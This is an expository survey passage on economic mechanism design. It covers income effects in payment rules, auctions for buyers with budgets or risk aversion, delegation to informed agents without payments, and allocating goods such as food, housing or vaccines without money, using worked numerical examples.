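If the set of preferences is rich, even an arbitrarily small income effect removes the free constant from Myerson's formula, so an allocation rule has at most one truthful payment rule. Suppose a seller offers a painting for 100, and then considers charging 80 and giving 20 to everyone who does not buy. Quasilinear buyers make the same choices under both schemes, since buying still costs 100 more than not buying. But a buyer who would have paid at most 99 may be willing to give up 102 after receiving the 20, and so buys the painting under the second scheme. The two payment rules then lead to different allocations.

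Kazumura and colleagues also show that a seller who cares only about revenue never needs to pay people who get the worst alternative. They turn any truthful mechanism that everyone accepts into another that charges zero for the worst alternative and collects at least as much from every type. The construction may change the allocation, so it does not help the landlord, who cares about who lives where.

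For a single object and a single buyer, the best mechanism without lotteries is a posted price. The best price depends only on the distribution of what the buyer would pay for the object before paying or receiving anything, so income effects matter only through that distribution. The results do not cover lotteries or strict budget limits.

### Budgets and approximately optimal auctions

A budget is an extreme case of rising marginal disutility from payment, because the buyer cannot pay beyond a fixed limit. A seller who knows neither values nor budgets may be unable to rank buyers by willingness to pay. For example, a buyer with a value of 100 and a budget of 20 will pay at most 20 for an object, while a buyer with a value and a budget of 50 will pay up to 50. But for a 10% chance of the object, the first will pay up to 10 and the second only up to 5. Feng, Hartline and Li note in *Selling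 to Non-linear Agents* that even with one such buyer, the optimal mechanism is known only through a differential equation that is generally intractable.

Feng and colleagues instead ask each buyer for a demand curve, which gives the chance of winning that the buyer would purchase at each price per unit of probability. At a unit price of 80, the buyer with a value of 100 and a budget of 20 would buy a 25% chance for 20. For identical objects and buyers who each want one, Feng and colleagues construct auctions in which each buyer's unit price depends only on the other buyers' reports, and each buyer gets the chance they demand at that price. Reporting the true demand curve is then a dominant strategy whatever the shape of the buyer's utility.

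The best such auction is a modified second-price auction when there is one object, all buyers draw their values and budgets from the same distribution, and a regularity condition holds. It replaces each bid with the smaller of the buyer's value and the buyer's budget divided by a random number between 0 and 1. A buyer with a budget of 20 who faces a price of 80 wins with probability 1/4, which matches their demand curve. An ordinary second-price auction would shut this buyer out and can lose almost all of the revenue. For risk-averse buyers, the best auction of this kind is the second-price auction with the reserve that is optimal under risk neutrality, so the seller doesn't need to know how risk averse they are.

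If the seller knows only the expected demand curves, no mechanism guarantees more revenue across all the preferences that fit them. A seller with full knowledge of the distribution of preferences could do better. Feng and colleagues bound the gain by multiplying two factors. One measures how far the auction falls short with ordinary quasilinear buyers, and it is at most 1.67 for a single object and approaches 1 as the number of objects grows. The other compares the best menu of lotteries for a single buyer with the best unit price. Under standard assumptions on the distribution of values, this factor is at most:

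- e, or about 2.72, for any degree of risk aversion;
- 3 for private budgets that are independent of values;
- 1 for budgets that the seller knows.

There is no such limit when budgets and values are correlated. If buyers with lower values have larger budgets, for example, the seller can offer those buyers terms with a small chance of a very large payment. Buyers with higher values cannot afford that payment, so they cannot pose as buyers with lower values.

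These bounds describe the worst case. In numerical examples with 200 buyers and 20 objects, Feng and colleagues find that even a simpler scheme, which offers unit prices to buyers one at a time until the objects run out, comes much closer to the maximum revenue. An upper bound on that maximum exceeds the scheme's revenue by only 15% for risk-averse buyers and 10% for buyers with budgets.

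## Truthful allocation without money

Schools, food banks and housing authorities often allocate goods without charging for them, and employers let staff make decisions without charging them for the right. In many such problems, each option still gives a payoff that is affine in the type, so the value function U is a maximum of affine functions and therefore convex. The allocation determines the slope of each affine function, and payments let the designer choose any intercept. Without payments, the allocation also determines the intercept, so convexity is no longer enough for a mechanism to implement U. The extra condition depends on what the designer can allocate.

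### Delegating a decision

The economist Bengt Holmström began the study of *delegation* in 1977. A principal, such as a firm's head office, lets a better-informed agent, such as a manager, choose an action a, but can limit the available actions. The agent's type is the state of the world, written s in this section. The agent's payoff is −(a − s)², so their favourite action is s itself. The term −s² is the same for every action, so we can drop it. What remains is

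2as − a²,

a straight line in s. It touches the parabola s² at s = a and lies below it everywhere else, because the gap between them is (s − a)². A set of permitted actions is therefore a menu of tangents to the parabola.

*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) gives an example in which the agent may choose only 1/6 or 2/3. The two tangents cross at 5/12, so the agent switches to the higher action there. Charging the agent 1/12 for the lower action would move the switch to 1/3, but payments are not allowed.

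Lotteries can partly replace payments. If an option leads to a random action with mean m, the agent's expected payoff is

2ms − m² − (the variance of the action).

This line is parallel to the tangent at m and lies below it by the variance. A lottery with mean 1/6 and variance 1/12 therefore affects the agent's choices in the same way as the charge, but the principal gets a less predictable action instead of money.

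Every option's line thus lies on or below a tangent to the parabola, so U must be convex and lie on or below s². Conversely, any convex function that lies on or below s² for every real number s comes from a truthful mechanism. A line of slope k that touches U from below never rises above s², so it lies on or below the parabola's tangent of slope k, which is the line for the action k/2. The principal can produce the lower line by offering a lottery with mean k/2 and variance equal to the vertical gap between the two lines.

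### A ceiling on the action

Suppose s lies between 0 and 1, and the principal permits every action from 0 to 0.6. In states up to 0.6, the agent chooses their favourite action. In higher states, they choose 0.6. The value function is

- s² for s up to 0.6;
- 1.2s − 0.36 for higher s.

Its graph follows the parabola up to s = 0.6 and then follows the tangent at that point, reaching 0.84 at s = 1, where the parabola reaches 1.

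This ceiling is optimal if s is uniformly distributed and the principal's ideal action is always 0.2 below the agent's. The principal's payoff, −(a − s + 0.2)², then equals 2as − a² − 0.4a plus a term that no mechanism can change. Since the slope of U is twice the average action, the principal wants to maximise

∫₀¹ U(s) ds − 0.2·(U(1) − U(0)).

Up to s = 0.6, U is at most s², so its integral over this range is at most 0.072. Because U is convex, between 0.6 and 1 it lies on or below the straight segment joining its values at those two points, so its integral there is at most 0.2·U(0.6) + 0.2·U(1). The second term cancels the −0.2·U(1) in the objective, and the first is at most 0.072 because U(0.6) is at most 0.36. Since U(0) is at most 0, no mechanism can achieve more than 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.144. The ceiling achieves this value, so lotteries cannot help the principal here.

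With the ceiling, the average squared distance between the action and the principal's ideal is 0.029. It would be 0.040 if the agent could choose freely, and 0.083 if the principal chose the best fixed action, 0.3, without consulting the agent.

Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, proves that if the two ideals differ by a constant and the density of s is *log-concave* (its logarithm is concave), then it is optimal to permit an interval of actions, which may be a single action. The uniform and normal distributions both have log-concave densities.

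### Agents who can act alone

Augias and Uhe show that if the agent has outside options, the possible value functions form another convex function interval, bounded below by the best outside payoff and above by the full-discretion payoff. They also limit the slopes of U to the range of the agent's favourite actions. When the principal's and agent's ideal actions differ by a constant and the density is log-concave, they find that better outside options lead the principal to grant more discretion.

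In the example, suppose the agent can always take the action 0.8 without permission. Then U(1) must be at least 0.96, and the best ceiling rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the agent can always take the action 1, the principal does best by imposing no ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.6, the agent would choose 1 in every state above 0.8, and the average squared distance from the principal's ideal would be 0.045, compared with 0.040 without a ceiling.

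Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk find a similar effect for a regulator who can restrict a monopolist's prices but cannot tax or subsidise the firm. With linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs, the best rule is a price cap, and the cap is higher if the firm can shut down instead of operating at a loss.

They solve this problem by converting it into one about information. Suppose an agent does not know s and chooses the action equal to its expected value. The principal reveals s if it is below 0.6 and otherwise reveals only that it is at least 0.6, so the agent's estimate is then 0.8. Let G(z) be the probability that the estimate is at most z. Twice the area under G up to s is s² up to 0.6, then 1.2s − 0.36 up to 0.8, and then 2s − 1. This is the value function of an informed agent who may choose any action up to 0.6, or the action 1. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove in general that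 choosing which actions to permit, when the two extreme actions must stay available, is equivalent to choosing how to divide the states into intervals before telling the agent which interval contains the true state.

### Several decisions at once

Kleiner's main characterisation allows actions and states with any number of components. The agent's payoff from action a in state s is a·s + b(a), where b is differentiable and strictly concave, so the agent dislikes risk in the action. Let h(s) be the agent's highest payoff in state s when every action is allowed. A function U is the value function of some truthful mechanism if and only if U is convex and U(s) ≤ h(s) for every s. In the example above, h is the parabola s².

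The condition must hold for "every s", including states that never occur. Suppose s lies between 0 and 1, and consider the line U(s) = 4s − 3. It is convex and lies on or below s² on this range. But its slope of 4 requires an average action of 2, which gives the agent at most 0 at s = 1, where U is 1. The condition fails outside the state space, since any convex extension of U must be at least 5 at s = 2, where s² is only 4. With payments, the principal could pay the agent the difference.

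The characterisation shows what a principal can gain by linking decisions. Suppose there are two decisions, their states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the principal's ideal for each action is β below the agent's. If β is at least 1/2 and the principal treats the decisions separately, leaving the agent no discretion is best. Kleiner shows that the principal does better by fixing the sum of the two actions at 1 − 2β and letting the agent choose how to divide it. The agent wants both actions to be higher than the principal does, but has no reason to misrepresent which of the two should be higher. Fixing the sum halves the average squared distance from the principal's ideal, from 1/12 to 1/24 per decision.

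For β between 0 and 1/2, the best set of permitted actions has a curved boundary and is not convex. The rate at which the agent can trade one action against the other varies along the boundary.

Lotteries are also necessary for an optimal mechanism if the principal and the agent agree about one decision and the principal cares little about it. For example, head office might let a manager spend more on a favoured project only if the manager accepts an unpredictable budget for a second one. The risk deters the manager from exaggerating the first project's needs, and head office loses little from it.

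### Dividing goods among people with different needs

*Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) studies a designer who has fixed supplies of several goods and wants to maximise their total value to the recipients. Only the recipients know how much they value each good, and they cannot pay.

With two goods, a recipient who values them at v₁ and v₂ per unit gets v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ from the quantities x₁ and x₂. Doubling both values does not change which option the recipient prefers, so choices can reveal only the ratio of the values. Let s be v₂/(v₁ + v₂), the second good's share of the total. Dividing the payoff by v₁ + v₂ gives

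(1 − s)·x₁ + s·x₂,

which is again a straight line in s. Its height is x₁ at s = 0 and x₂ at s = 1. Since quantities cannot be negative, no option's line may fall below zero at either end.

This limits how fast U can grow. Tokarski shows that a non-negative function U comes from a truthful mechanism if and only if it is convex, U(s)/s never rises with s, and U(s)/(1 − s) never falls. If s rises by 10%, for example, U can rise by at most 10%. The function s² is convex but breaks this rule. Its tangent at s = 1 equals −1 at s = 0, so the designer would have to take a unit of the first good away from the recipient. With more goods, U divided by any one good's share can never rise as the recipient's value for that good rises relative to every other.

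The simplest menu offers a quantity of each good on its own, with the quantities set so that demand equals supply. Giving everyone the same budget of artificial money and letting them buy goods at market-clearing prices gives the same outcome. Tokarski proves that this is essentially the only truthful and Pareto-efficient mechanism, meaning that no other division of the supplies would make some recipients better off and none worse off. But it does not always maximise total value.

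Suppose a charity has one tonne of food per food bank, and half of the total is fresh and half tinned. Half the food banks are flexible. They have few other donors and value either kind at 10 per tonne. The rest are selective and value their preferred kind at 6 per tonne and the other at 2, with equal numbers preferring each kind. If every food bank gets a tonne of one kind, and the selective ones get the kind they prefer, the average value is 8. The charity can instead let each food bank choose between 0.8 tonnes of either kind and a bundle with 0.6 tonnes of each. The selective food banks value their best two options equally, so they are willing to take 0.8 tonnes of their preferred kind. The flexible ones take the bundle, and the average value rises to 8.4. The bundle gets more food to the food banks that need it most, because they care least about which kind they receive.

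If the selective food banks had the greater need, the bundle would send food to the wrong recipients, and the charity has no similar way to reward selectiveness. The bundle also loses some value when flexible recipients are not quite indifferent. If their second choice were worth 8 instead of 10, the average value with the bundle would be only 7.8.

Tokarski finds that, with two goods, the best menu always consists of two single-good options, with or without one mixed bundle. For any number of goods, Tokarski gives an exact test of whether the single-good menu is optimal. When the goods are symmetric and equally plentiful, that menu is optimal if people with higher values for their favourite good tend to be more selective. This condition holds when values are independent and uniformly distributed, but it may fail in public housing, where Tokarski cites evidence that poorer applicants are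 less selective. In that case, a housing authority could offer a shorter waiting list to applicants who agree to accept any suitable home.

### Goods of uncertain quality

In *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, the designer wants to give a good, such as a vaccine or a donated organ, to as many people as possible, but people want it only if its quality is high. The good is worth 1 to everyone or −1 to everyone, with equal probability, and there is enough for all. A person's type s is their private belief that the good is worth 1. The designer can influence people's choices without payments by making one person's allocation depend on what others report.

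Suppose an option gives a person the good with probability g if its quality is high and with probability l if it is low. The expected payoff is

s·g − (1 − s)·l = s·(g + l) − l,

so U is again a maximum of affine functions. Participation requires U to be at least zero. U also cannot exceed the payoff from getting the good exactly when everyone's information together favours it.

Not every convex function between these bounds is feasible. The larger of 0 and 2s − 3/2 may satisfy both, but a slope of 2 requires g = l = 1, and the intercept is then −1, not −3/2. The paper avoids this difficulty by using the designer's objective. If U is below 2s − 1 for some types, the designer can add the option of always getting the good. The types who switch to it are better off and get the good more often. An optimal U therefore lies on or above the larger of 0 and 2s − 1, and every convex function between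 this lower bound and the upper one is feasible. (One remark in the paper gives the lower bound as 0, which would wrongly readmit the function just excluded.)

With two people and beliefs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the upper bound is again s². The optimal U is 0 up to s = 3/8, follows the tangent 1.5s − 9/16 up to s = 3/4, and then follows the parabola. In terms of allocations:

- A person with a belief below 3/8 never gets the good.
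- A person with a belief between 3/8 and 3/4 gets it if the other's belief is at least 1/4.
- A person with a higher belief gets it if the two beliefs add up to at least 1.

Each person gets the good with probability 0.526. The probability would be 0.5 if people decided for themselves using only their own beliefs, or if the designer always followed the combined evidence.

The designer excludes the most pessimistic people even when the combined evidence would persuade them to accept the good. An option that suited them would provide the good only when others were very optimistic. People with intermediate beliefs would also choose that option, to avoid getting a low-quality good, and would receive the good less often than they do without that option.

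The same three groups appear whenever the density of beliefs is log-concave. But for some other distributions, the designer cannot improve on letting people decide for themselves.

Payments can remove the need for exclusion, and so can waiting times, even though the wasted time benefits nobody. Suppose the designer imposes a wait only when other people's reports are favourable. Optimists think such reports are more likely, so they expect to wait longer than pessimists who choose the same option. This discourages optimists from posing as pessimists, so the designer can also serve people with low beliefs.
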